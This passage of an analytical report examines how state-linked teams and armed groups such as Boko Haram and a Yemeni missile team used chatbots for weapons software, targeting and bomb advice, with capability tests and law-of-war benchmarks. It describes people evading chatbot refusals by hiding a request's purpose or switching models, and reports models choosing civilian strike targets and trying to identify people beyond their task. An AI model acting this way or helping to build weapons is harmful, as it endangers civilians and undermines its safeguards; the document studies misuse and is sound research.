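### The anti-torpedo proposal

Another China-based user, GTG-17001, mostly had Claude write documents. One was a specification for the fire-control system of an anti-torpedo weapon, which is meant to stop an incoming torpedo before it reaches the ship. The fire-control system is the logic that aims and times the response. The specification was written to win approval from a Chinese defence manufacturer. Approval would have moved the work on to technical certification and operational testing. Claude also produced a technical proposal of more than 200 pages, slides for executives, and a comparison, based on public information, with American anti-torpedo and anti-submarine programmes.

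After each draft of the proposal, the user told Claude to act as a hostile expert reviewer, then used the criticism to improve the next version. This takes less effort than convening a review panel, but because Claude also wrote the drafts, it is likely to miss some of its own mistakes when reviewing them.

The user claimed to be an equipment manufacturer in the US defence sector but was writing a procurement proposal in Chinese. Anthropic assesses that the user was associated with a Chinese manufacturer hoping to supply the PLA Navy. It could not identify the company, but it banned the account. Besides the documents, the user had produced parts of the fire-control software and a set of tests for them. There is no public record of the manufacturer approving the specification or of anyone building the weapon.

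The paperwork matters because a weapon that needs certification can't reach a ship without it. Anthropic thinks Claude shortened the time needed for both the compliance papers and the fire-control logic.

### The drone swarm

The drone-swarm project, GTG-27005, has the loosest connection to a state. Anthropic judges that it was probably run by a small freelance team in Russia that had ties to a regional university and did both civilian and military work. It does not consider the team a state entity. The team claimed funding from the Ministry of Defence and two Russian technology programmes. Anthropic could not verify this, and freelancers looking for contracts have a reason to exaggerate their backing.

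The team started the project, which it called DronDoc or Serafim, in mid-May 2026. Anthropic's reporting period ended in August, so the team's work with Claude lasted less than four months. The team used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and test code in the project's files. The planned swarm of small kamikaze drones would share information and keep coordinating if some failed. Other parts of the software steered a drone to its target by camera, detected things by sound, and located enemy drone operators from their control signals.

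The team scraped Ukrainian combat footage from the internet and used it to train a vision model that sorted what it detected into "enemy" and "friendly", with Russian systems on an approved list. Anthropic mentions no category for civilians, even though the swarm's onboard language model could select a person as a target. Combat footage mostly shows soldiers and vehicles, so the model probably had few examples of civilians to train on and might well classify them as enemy or friendly.

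The team repeatedly used a fixed point in Ukraine's Donetsk region as its demonstration target, but there is no report that any of the drones ever flew. When Anthropic banned the accounts, the team had run simulations and put code on real circuit boards. Anthropic says that in each of its weapons-development cases, banning every account it could link to the actor shut down the whole operation, but it can be sure of this only for the part that ran on Claude.

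### Small teams that already knew the work

Anthropic says the users in these weapons-development cases already had access to the hardware and expertise in it, and used Claude to build and refine the software. This description also fits the Yemeni weapons team, which Anthropic says used Claude Code in place of human software engineers.

Most of the groups also appear to have been small, though a large organisation could be behind a single login. In the third Chinese case, GTG-17003, the user described leading a team of three that wrote and edited defence intelligence. The team used Claude to collect public information on high-power microwave weapons, including an anti-drone-swarm weapon that had become public only days earlier, and to draft briefings for senior party, military or security officials. The team also tried to work out which company supplied a particular component, so that China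 could reverse-engineer the weapon and develop countermeasures. Anthropic calls the team's methods "state-grade" because of the range of sources and the formal analytic techniques it used.

Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, concludes that AI lets very small groups do work that used to take large numbers of spies, engineers or hackers. The teams look small, but nobody has shown how many people the same work would have taken without Claude. None of the projects is known to have put a weapon into service.

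Nearly everything these users made was software or documents, partly because language models produce text and partly because offline work, such as soldering a board, rarely shows up in account records. The users split their work across many sessions to conceal its purpose, and Anthropic can describe only the users it caught. A more careful team, or one that used Claude only for routine code, might never appear in such a report.

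The strongest link to a state service is in an espionage case. Anthropic says its attribution of GTG-20006 is consistent with public reporting that ties the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. GTG-20006 scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. It also copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days reverse-engineering that system to learn its design, parts and suppliers. This information could be more useful than the freelancers' simulated swarm to an army that faces such drones every day.

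### What OpenAI has reported

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024 and had disrupted over 40 networks by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Its cases mainly involve propaganda, hacking and fraud. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes one of the cases closest to military intelligence, in which accounts used ChatGPT to help with phishing and scripting, in a pattern that fitted the Chinese state's intelligence needs. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers Russian and Iranian influence campaigns that hid behind fake journalists and a think tank.

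In 2025, OpenAI believed that most bad actors were adding AI to old methods to move faster, not gaining new offensive capabilities, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. A year later, Anthropic found something similar among people who already knew how to build weapons, though unlike the actors OpenAI described, these users were doing engineering.

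Weapons teams may prefer Claude for programming. It is also possible that similar teams use ChatGPT and that OpenAI hasn't found them, or hasn't published what it found. Anthropic identified weapons software as a new category of misuse only after its November 2025 report, so a company can publish threat reports for some time before such cases appear in them. Anthropic also told other AI companies about users it found working on their platforms. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different models at different stages of their work, so one company's records may not cover a whole project.

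### Open-weight models in Chinese military research

Chinese military researchers were adapting American models well before any of these accounts existed. In November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper published that June by Chinese researchers, including some at the Academy of Military Sciences, the institution in the later air-defence case. They had further trained Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, on military dialogue to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering questions. Meta's terms banned military use, and the company called the PLA's use unauthorised, but it could not stop the researchers because they had their own copy of the model.

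The ChatBIT paper does not prove that open-weight models strengthen China's military, although the tool is often cited as proof. ChatBIT was trained on only about 100,000 military dialogue records. A Meta research executive called that a drop in the ocean and wondered what it could have achieved. Reuters found no indication that the tool had entered service.

Llama is now little used in this field because Chinese companies release strong open-weight models of their own. In October 2025, Reuters reviewed Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records and found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that referred to models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. One referred to Qwen, Alibaba's model family. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could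 assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they estimated would take human planners 48 hours.

Tenders from military units asking for DeepSeek systems are decent evidence of demand. The university's figure is much less informative because it measures how fast the system produces assessments, not whether a competent planner would agree with them. Public documents are also not enough to establish how many of these systems Chinese units have received.

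DeepSeek and Qwen are open to the Chinese military, so a researcher with a self-hosted model most likely turned to Claude because it was better at building the software. The self-hosted model, which Anthropic doesn't name, could then run inside that software on an internal network that no American company can see. This arrangement suits a military user, who gets the stronger model's help during development without depending on it afterwards.

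### MizarVision

Iran may also have benefited from commercial AI without needing access to a model. MizarVision, a Hangzhou company founded in 2021, publishes satellite images in which AI software has labelled aircraft, ships and air-defence batteries. Anyone can view these images for free. The labelling is more like the work of the vision software in Maven than that of a chatbot.

The company posted labelled images of Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia at least half a dozen times in the week before the Iran war, according to *US Intelligence Says Chinese Satellite Imagery of Bases Is Helping Iran* (Zwartz and Calderwood, 2026). The images showed the positions of Patriot batteries on 24 February and of dozens of aircraft on 27 February. Less than 48 hours after the 27 February post, Iran attacked the base and seriously wounded an American service member, who later died. A source in the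 Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told the journalists that Iran's Revolutionary Guards were monitoring the images and that specific equipment identified in them "clearly became targets". A second American government source confirmed that this was the classified assessment.

The timing is suggestive but not enough on its own to establish the claim. Prince Sultan is a large, well-known base, and an attacker would want to hit the aircraft and Patriots there with or without a Chinese company's labels. More convincing evidence would be a strike on something that had recently moved and whose new position Iran could have learned only from MizarVision. If American intelligence agencies have found such a case, they haven't published it.

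Iran also had better sources. Johnson, Andringa and colleagues (2026) report in *Iran Used Chinese Spy Satellite To Target US Bases* that the Revolutionary Guards bought a Chinese satellite already in orbit and used it to target American forces, possibly including in a strike on Prince Sultan on 14 March. The French think tank Ifri (2026) puts the satellite's resolution at about 50 centimetres, far sharper than that of Iran's own satellites. Ifri says only that MizarVision's images may also have contributed. The Washington Post has reported that Russia was also giving Iran targeting information.

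The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026) reports that American officials and experts disagreed about how serious the threat was. A person in China's private defence industry who knew MizarVision's platform said the company had no real-time access to American imaging sources. The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by To Vima, could not determine whether or how Iran used Chinese imagery in its operations. So it is credible that Iranian officers looked at the posts, but it is unknown how much the posts added to what they already had.

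The company's relationship with the Chinese state is just as unclear. The state owns 5.5 percent of the company, a small share by Chinese standards, and the company holds the certification that suppliers to the PLA need. Michael Dahm, an aerospace specialist at George Washington University's Elliott School, told Zwartz and Calderwood that giving images away is a bad business model and that prolonged free publication would make him suspect hidden financing. His suspicion is reasonable, though free posts about American carriers are also good advertising for a young company that sells military analysis.

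On 8 May 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese satellite companies, MizarVision, The Earth Eye and Chang Guang. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the State Department accuses The Earth Eye of providing imagery to Iran, and Chang Guang of collecting images to meet Iranian requests. It says only that MizarVision published open-source images of American military activity. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "maliciously linking and smearing", as quoted in The Star's *Chinese company that tracked US bombers over Iran wears sanctions with pride* (2026).

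## How have non-state armed groups used them?

The two best-documented cases are in Nigeria and Yemen. Former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria, say that both of its factions set up teams to ask ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots about bombs, weapons and tactics. These accounts are from memory, and nobody has produced the chat records. In northern Yemen, a team had Claude write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The evidence for this case is Anthropic's account records, and none of the people involved have spoken about it.

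### Boko Haram's AI units

Boko Haram's insurgency has killed about 43,000 people and displaced 3.1 million, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Its two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to Islamic State's international network, and JAS, which is known by the initials of its Arabic name.

Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published a study of AI use in both factions on 10 July 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, according to ADF Magazine. Juelich told France 24 (*How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, 2026) that people rarely talk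 about this subject, but her interviewees did because she had worked on the group for almost a decade.

The interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Having several chatbots was useful because one might answer a question that another refused. If a company blocked an account, trained users switched to a different one.

Both factions had dedicated AI units of five to 20 people who worked behind the front line. They asked the chatbots questions, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and managed the accounts and paid subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves, so they passed questions to a commander or a unit member, who relayed the answers. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) attributes the restriction to leaders wanting to oversee how their people used AI.

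Former ISWAP members said that Islamic State began sending foreign trainers in about 2023. At one session, the trainers used a projector to show 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory how a chatbot worked. They also supplied laptops, encrypted connections and accounts, and taught people how to get past a chatbot's refusals. Former JAS members described similar training from different jihadist contacts.

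Juelich infers that Islamic State has probably trained other affiliates too, because it spreads technical skills across its network. This is a reasonable guess, because the group has long moved bomb makers and drone specialists around, but her interviewees all came from Boko Haram and could not confirm it.

#### What they asked for

Fighters wanted help identifying captured weapons, repairing faulty ones, planning raids and working out afterwards what had gone wrong. They also asked about logistics and avoiding detection. A former JAS commander said that a chatbot's advice had made the group's bombs more powerful. This is the most serious reported benefit, and comparing blast records from before and after the training could in principle test it. Juelich did not try to measure how much AI had improved the group's capabilities.

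One former fighter said that the group once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, and that AI helped it learn that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. The advice is sound but very old, and losing 60 men gave commanders a strong reason to reconsider their tactics anyway. It is hard to tell from his account whether the chatbot changed their minds or supported a change they were already considering.

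ISWAP members asked a chatbot how to jump motorcycles over the trenches that the Nigerian military had dug around its bases, after seeing motorcycles jump over obstacles in a film. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. A former member told Juelich that the group could clear the trenches the next time it attacked. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes another former fighter, who told her that "Trial and error can kill you", whereas AI gives accuracy, although the 18 deaths show that ISWAP was still learning by trial and error.

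Press accounts differ on how much effect Juelich attributes to AI. HSToday reports that she does not claim AI made possible any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. But ASIS International quotes a passage in which several improvements together "enabled complex operations, such as coordinated multi-site drone attacks". The two statements can both be true if some of those improvements had nothing to do with AI, but the second is a much stronger claim. The interviews quoted in the press mostly concern raids, bombs and captured weapons, and no one in them attributes a multi-site drone attack to a chatbot's help.

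### How good is the evidence from the interviews?

Juelich spoke with most of her interviewees more than once, and with some many times, so she could check their accounts for contradictions. But the interviews still came from only 27 people, all of whom had left the group and were willing to talk to a foreign researcher. Former fighters may want to please the interviewer, and they may also credit a machine with ideas they would rather not take responsibility for.

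If only trusted operators could use the chatbots, many other members knew about them second-hand. A fighter who received advice from the AI unit could not easily tell whether it came from ChatGPT, a foreign trainer sitting next to the operator, or a manual. The technical specialists are therefore much better witnesses to what the chatbots answered, but they also have the most reason to exaggerate how useful their work was.

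The testimony is more credible because former members of both factions described units, training and restricted access, even though the factions are rivals with separate foreign contacts. The motorcycle story is also an odd thing to invent, since it makes the group look reckless. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported his own early findings.

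Press accounts also disagree about when the interviews took place. France 24 puts the latest in mid-2025, the Washington Examiner dates them to 2025 and 2026, and Small Wars Journal dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. Small Wars Journal probably confused the period the interviews cover with when Juelich held them. *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, an AFP report carried by eNCA, states that the AI use dates from 2023 and 2024, with one informant able to speak about 2025. Google's chatbot was called Bard until February 2024, so people who remembered it as Gemini were probably describing use in 2024 or later.

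The interviews are therefore evidence about models more than two years old. Companies have since changed their safeguards, as Juelich acknowledges. The models have also become far more capable, so a similar unit today could get fewer answers, or much better ones.

Researchers who watched these groups online saw much more modest uses of AI. A June 2025 article from the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2025) described AI use by African terrorist groups as emerging and unsophisticated. It cited a report that ISWAP was using AI to edit videos and written messages. Juelich's interviewees described roughly the same years. The difference is most likely because groups publish their propaganda but keep their bomb-making questions private, so researchers studying their Telegram channels mostly find propaganda.

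The companies that made the chatbots could check much of what has been reported, because the units had paid subscriptions, which leave billing details, connection data and often the conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic described their rules and safeguards to the Washington Examiner, but in the replies the paper printed, neither company said whether it had looked for the units' accounts or found them. Laptops captured from an AI unit would be even better evidence, because they might show which answers the operators had saved and passed on.

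### The missile team in northern Yemen

By contrast, in its Yemen case, GTG-87001, Anthropic could read what the team typed but had a limited view of the wider weapons programme.

The team was working on three projects. The first was a guided rocket that would home in on its target in the last phase of flight, using a flight computer comparable to a phone's. The second was a multi-stage ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres, about the distance from northern Yemen to Tel Aviv. The third was the R2000 missile family. One version was to carry a hypersonic glide vehicle, which separates from its booster and then manoeuvres through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound.

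The rocket was by far the furthest along of the three projects, and the only one Anthropic reports the team firing. Only a few countries have built a hypersonic glide vehicle, and they had large research budgets and wind tunnels. Giving a chatbot a range goal doesn't show that the team could meet it, so the second and third projects are better evidence of what the team wanted than of what it could build.

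The team used Claude to develop the guidance, navigation and control software, which estimates a vehicle's position and orientation, compares them with the intended ones, and moves the control surfaces to correct the difference. The team ran several copies of Claude at once. One wrote code, another did research, and a third reviewed the first one's code. Many ordinary software companies now work this way, and it saves a lot of labour.

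Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the team's requests. Others got through because the team hid what the software was for.

Anthropic has not said whether the rocket test failed because of the guidance code, the motor, a sensor or something else, and it may not know. The failure therefore does not establish that Claude's code was bad. Anthropic also has not said what Claude answered when the team came back to ask why the rocket had failed, so it is unclear whether Claude solved the problem. Anthropic has no evidence that the team ever fielded a working weapon.

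Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the team had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline and needs neither Claude nor MATLAB, a commercial program engineers commonly use for this work. The team can no longer use Claude through those accounts to write and review code, but it can still simulate many flights of a design before launching a real rocket. The toolkit's usefulness depends on how closely it matches the real rocket, and a well-recorded failed flight would provide some of the data needed to improve it.

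#### Were they Houthis?

Anthropic does not name the group, but AFP considers the Houthis likely to be involved because they control much of northern Yemen, including the capital, Sanaa (*Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons*, AFP story in The Express Tribune, 2026).

That argument is strong, although it rests only on geography. A team could hardly develop missiles and test-fire a rocket on Houthi territory without the movement's knowledge, and the Houthis would be the obvious customer. But the team could have been Houthi members, hired engineers or foreign advisers. Anthropic reported people doing engineering, so the headline's word "fighters" goes beyond what it reported.

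If the team did work for the Houthis, it was working for an unusual non-state group. The Houthis run a capital city, have Iran's backing and were already firing long-range missiles at Israel in 2023. A chatbot might let them write and change their missiles' guidance software themselves, with less help from Iran and without having to find scarce engineers. Boko Haram's units, by contrast, mostly wanted advice that people in the field could act on the same week.

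### Islamic State and al-Qaeda

If former ISWAP members are right, training commanders in Nigeria is Islamic State's most ambitious known use of chatbots. Most other evidence concerns what its branches publish and what its supporters discuss online.

GNET reports that in June 2025 the Khorasan branch, which is strongest in Afghanistan, described AI as a morally neutral tool and advised supporters on which products to use. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that the branch's media outlet, Voice of Khorasan, published guidance on AI that year. Telegram channels have since appeared that teach jihadists about AI in instalments. Much of the teaching is about avoiding detection, with lessons on encryption, online data security and dealing with AI-enabled surveillance. On another messaging platform, Islamic State supporters asked one another how to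 use "dark" language models, a loose term for models whose sellers or modifiers say they have no safeguards. Their requests for advice do not suggest much expertise.

Armed groups' use of AI looks more alarming when reporters merge different kinds of extremists. Just after describing supporters of Islamic State and right-wing groups, DW's article mentions extremists who share prompts, coordinate ways of getting answers out of chatbots and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. But the GNET analysis it draws on gives "sovereign citizens", people who deny that the law applies to them, as its example of the prompt sharing. They are a real problem for the police, but their habits don't show how a jihadist insurgency works.

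There is less evidence for al-Qaeda, whose main known use of AI has been making propaganda. Researchers who study the drones of JNIM, its affiliate in Mali, believe that the group has used AI to help modify them, according to DW. This military use is plausible given what former Boko Haram members describe. But DW does not specify that the AI was a chatbot, and it could just as well have been software that stabilises a drone or recognises objects.

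People acting alone account for many of the best-documented attacks involving AI, because police seize their phones and courts publish what was on them. For example, a 16-year-old wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates at a school in Finland in May 2025. Rueben Dass, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told DW that chatbots now give lone attackers some of the support that planners in conflict zones used to provide. ISWAP already had such planners, as well as money, captured weapons and people who could test a chatbot's answer and ask again if it failed.

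According to Small Wars Journal, Clara Broekaert and Lucas Webber found a significant rise in 2025 in documented terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools. The rise is hard to interpret because far more people used chatbots in 2025 than in 2023, so the number of attackers who had used one would have risen even if chatbots had made no difference to any attack. Investigators have also learned to look for chat logs. To find out whether AI leads to more attacks or deadlier ones, researchers would have to compare these plots with similar plots that didn't involve AI.

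### The sceptics

Many terrorism scholars doubt that any of this amounts to a large change. They point out that armed groups have tended to choose technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to get. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA timed bombs with a Swiss clockwork timer made to remind drivers when their parking ran out. A chatbot is cheap and easy to get, but it is less obviously reliable, since its wrong answers can sound as confident as its right ones. Using one also leaves a record with a company that may call the police.

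CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models and other widely available tools, using them opportunistically as AI becomes part of everyday software. It expects the result to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". In Asia Times's summary of the argument, AI makes existing tactics cheaper, faster and easier without creating a new kind of terrorism. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke object to the field's habit of treating every violent extremist as a quick and skilful adopter of new technology. Broekaert also co-wrote the analysis that found a rise in AI-assisted plots. The two positions are compatible because a tool can spread quickly among people who do not use it especially well.

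Sceptics also point out that a group needs internet access. In 2025 only about 13 percent of people in Chad, one of the countries where Boko Haram operates, used the internet. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary fighters are consulting chatbots on their phones. It is a weaker objection to Juelich's account, in which outsiders supplied the laptops and connections and a handful of operators asked questions for everyone else. A faction could run such a unit with only a few working connections.

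Juelich and the sceptics both describe groups using commercial products for familiar purposes. Juelich's study goes further on bombs, eNCA reports, finding that chatbots introduced new types of explosive device as well as improving existing ones. But she still calls the group's use of AI conventional. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that her research also found terrorists using AI for "operational assistance" more than for futuristic weapons. Her examples were surveillance, choosing targets and basic bomb-making guidance.

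The sources disagree about how quickly and deliberately the groups have adopted AI. According to the interviews, two rival factions had trained staff, paid accounts and rules on access as early as 2024, which does not fit well with the expectation of slow and opportunistic adoption. If the interviews are broadly accurate, the sceptics were wrong about this, at least for one unusually inventive movement. They may still be right about the effects, because an organisation can set up a unit, buy subscriptions and hold training sessions for a technology that turns out to help only a little, as businesses often do.

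A second disagreement is over what to compare a chatbot with. Dass and other sceptics compare it with the rest of the internet, where a determined person can already find bomb-making instructions, and conclude that it adds little. Juelich told AFP that the ability to ask specific questions and get step-by-step answers is new. Adam Hadley directs Tech Against Terrorism, the watchdog group whose own tests got usable answers from chatbots about a third of the time. He likewise told DW that having "a bomb-making coach" is very different from finding a manual.

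Hadley's argument is stronger where the obstacle is understanding. An amateur with a faulty device cannot learn from a manual which step he got wrong, and he may have nobody to ask except an AI model. Such coaching helps much less with other obstacles. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that lack of knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle to using catastrophic weapons. A group also needs materials and an organisation that can handle them, and it must want to use the weapon. Groups that depend on local people for recruits and money risk losing both if they kill indiscriminately.

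That restraint is stronger in some groups than in others. ISWAP split from JAS in 2016 partly over the older faction's attacks on Muslim civilians, so the two could make very different decisions about the same weapon. Some of Juelich's interviewees said that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, and some were open to the idea. Neither faction has acquired chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, ADF Magazine reports, and the AI use the interviewees described was conventional. Juelich treats their interest as a warning. A sceptic would answer that the main obstacle has always been capability. Al-Qaeda put considerable money and effort into chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s, but it has never shown that it could use them in a serious attack.

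## How much can the models add, and how reliable are they?

The most detailed public measurements come from Anthropic, which published them on the same day as its threat report. Its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, measured how well models could find people from their online posts and write flight software for simulated attack drones. Of the four Anthropic models tested, Sonnet 5 was generally the weakest; the others were Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. The team also tested open-weight models from China, which people banned by Anthropic can still use. The main one was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

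| Test | Best Claude model | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: median error | 37 km (Mythos Preview) | 384 km | 385 km |
| Photographs placed within 1 km | 23.7% (Mythos Preview) | 9.9% | 16.7% |
| Home located from posts: median error | 20.1 km (Mythos Preview) | 31.3 km | 26.4 km |
| Drone hits a parked, brightly coloured car | 80% (Opus 5) | 5% | 15% |
| Drone hits a car moving at road speed | 47% (Opus 5) | 0% | 1.6% |
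| Drone hits, all nine settings together | 20% (Opus 5) | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Payload lands within 5 m of a still target | Nearly every flight (Opus 5, Mythos 5) | 92% | 83% |

### Finding people

The account-linking test used 200 invented cases set in protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata, so it resembles police surveillance more than a battlefield. Mythos Preview did best at both matching accounts and sorting people into targets, associates and bystanders. Kimi K3 matched accounts about as well as the best Claude models in the easy and medium cases, but fell behind when the evidence was noisier and the people were more careful about what they posted.

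Mythos Preview's speed is more impressive than its scores. A typical case contained 37,000 words, which would take an analyst about two and a half hours just to read. The model delivered a full assessment in about 11 minutes. Anthropic argues that the cost of an analyst's time protects most people from this kind of search, since the data is often free or cheap.

The photograph test used 6,000 real pictures from Flickr, and the models had no search tools or location data. The median error was 37 km, compared with 151 km for the top 0.01 percent of players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess where a street scene is. The comparison is loose because the players saw different images and could look around in them. But looking around gave the players more information than the models had, so the best models probably now beat almost everyone at locating photographs.

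A location estimate that is off by 37 km is useless for a strike. The share of photographs placed within 1 km matters more to someone searching thousands of pictures for a few good leads. Opus 5 placed 18 percent within that distance, and Kimi K3's share was close to that. The searcher would still need a way to tell which guesses were good.

The third test used a week of posts from each of 1,697 Twitter users, collected in 2010. The models could search the web, within limits meant to stop them from looking up the answers. They all did about equally well, with median errors of 20 to 31 km, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York. At least one model reliably placed 135 of the users within 1 km of home. Of those, 95 had largely revealed their location by naming a street, a venue or a student hall. Only 17, or 1% of all the users, were located from clues such as slang, local television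 and bus lines. Anthropic attributes the other 23 mostly to luck.

These figures could understate what a determined user would get. The models often tried to identify people, though the task was only to locate them. In one case, two Mythos models took a surname from a user's memorial post for a grandmother and searched family records. They found the family's city but missed the user's home by about 90 km.

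### Drone software in simulation

In the main weapons test, each simulated launch began with a small drone in the air, 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle that the testers had already marked as the target. The model wrote the software that flew the drone the rest of the way and revised the code based on the results. Each attempt consisted of 12 launches.

Opus 5's 80 percent success rate was for a parked car that stood out from its surroundings. The rate dropped to 47 percent when the car drove at a steady speed, 30 percent when the testers added roadside clutter and varied the speed, and 8 percent when they painted the car a dull colour. No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys around it. Armies do all of these things, so the models failed in the conditions most like a war. But part of the difficulty came from the simulation, which gave the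 drone only one low-resolution camera. Anthropic notes that some real drones carry several cameras, or infrared ones.

The 20 percent across all nine settings counts every launch, including early ones made while the model was still debugging the code. It therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of a finished weapon, and the final version of the code may have done better.

Dropping a payload was easier. When the target moved at three metres per second, about the speed of a jogger, Mythos Preview dropped the payload within five metres of it in 77 percent of flights, and Kimi K3 did so in 53 percent. With gusting wind and a weaving target, Opus 5 succeeded in 28 percent of flights and Kimi K3 in almost none.

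Kimi K3 did worst when the testers interfered with satellite navigation, as both sides do in Ukraine. It flew well with a clean signal, but ended more than 100 metres from its destination when the signal was blocked or false. Opus 5 typically ended 15 to 20 metres away when the signal was blocked. Every model failed when a false signal drifted slowly.

### What the tests leave out

Uplift is how much more harm an actor can do with AI than with the best alternative, or how much faster the actor can do it. Anthropic did not measure it directly, which would have required giving similar teams the same task, some with a model and some without, and comparing the results. The alternative to a chatbot is often quite good. On current Ukrainian attack drones, the operator locks on to a target and onboard software flies the last few hundred metres, so a group that can buy such a system doesn't need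 a model to write that software.

The company regards its drone results as a minimum estimate of what the models can do, because they worked alone, without the internet, ready-made code or a person to read the flight data. That is reasonable for the software, but a working weapon also needs a motor, a reliable sensor and an explosive that goes off when it should, and a simulation can't show whether a group could get those right. The invented social media posts have a similar weakness, since they contain repeated, artificial phrasing that real posts wouldn't.

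Anthropic also sells one of the products it tested. Strong scores are good publicity for Claude, and the company uses the results to argue for restricting rivals in authoritarian countries, in particular by protecting democracies' lead in chips. However, few firms would want to publicise their product's ability to guide a drone into a car. The tests would be more convincing if another organisation repeated them and included models from OpenAI and Google, for which Anthropic gives no scores.

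### Who gains most?

Anthropic expects the models to help both small groups that lack experts and states that have too few analysts or engineers. These groups and states probably benefit in different ways.

Finding people in bulk requires large amounts of data, which a security service already has or can buy. If it held 10,000 files like those in the account-linking test, about 12 analysts would need a year to read them all once. A hundred copies of a model working at Mythos Preview's speed would finish in less than a day. Insurgent groups would gain much less, because they seldom have files like these.

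Drone software is most useful to people who have drones and explosives but no guidance engineer. The users Anthropic banned in Yemen and Russia were roughly in this position, though they already had some expertise. Large militaries employ such engineers, so they would mostly save time. A group that mainly wants advice on raids and homemade bombs, as Boko Haram's factions reportedly did, may have no use for guidance code. Materials and manufacturing would still be an obstacle for all of them.

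Kimi K3's results also suggest that a ban from Claude would hinder someone writing guidance software much more than someone sorting social media profiles, who could switch to an open-weight model and lose rather little. This difference would last at least until open-weight models catch up.

### Would a model recommend an unlawful strike?

A staff officer planning strikes needs a model that is right nearly every time, not just one that can do the task. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how models choose targets in a simulated air war. In each simulation, one model ran six imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country each turn from a menu of 30. Half the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as power stations, and five on purely civilian targets, such as a hospital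 or a refugee camp. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times with each of three models.

Llama 3.1 chose at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth. The menu clearly labelled these targets, so the models weren't mistaking them for military ones. Average expected casualties per strike on civilian and dual-use targets also rose during the simulated war, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall based these casualty values on past attacks and intended them only for comparing models.

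The rates are much lower per decision. A run could contain 252 actions, and even Llama 3.1 averaged only 3.5 civilian strikes per run, or 1.4 percent, while Gemini 2.5 averaged less than 0.4 percent. Choosing at random would have produced about 42 civilian strikes per run. An officer who ordered an attack on a refugee camp once in every few hundred decisions would be unacceptable, but the results don't show that the models chose targets without regard to civilians.

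Other features of the experiment make its results hard to apply to a real headquarters. About half the options on the menu were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have made the models more likely to choose one, and there were no human players for comparison. The models were playing governments at war, whereas a planner using Maven might ask for a list of radars near a flight path. All three models are also now old.

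*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. When a legal constraint applied, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended a plan that respected the laws of war 92 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85 percent. Large open-weight models scored between 76 and 82 percent. The most common violation was disproportionate force, and models usually erred because they failed to identify that a rule applied.

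Small models that can run on a laptop scored poorly, at 31 to 38.5 percent, and took about half a minute per decision. Compressing them to run faster lowered their scores further, in one case to 7.5 percent. The Russian drone-swarm team planned to rely on an onboard model of this general kind.

The larger models' plans were also worse for urban fighting, insurgencies and wars in which one side was much stronger, conditions found in many recent wars. The scores are somewhat uncertain because the three language models that did the grading, using checklists written by military lawyers, were also among the models being graded.

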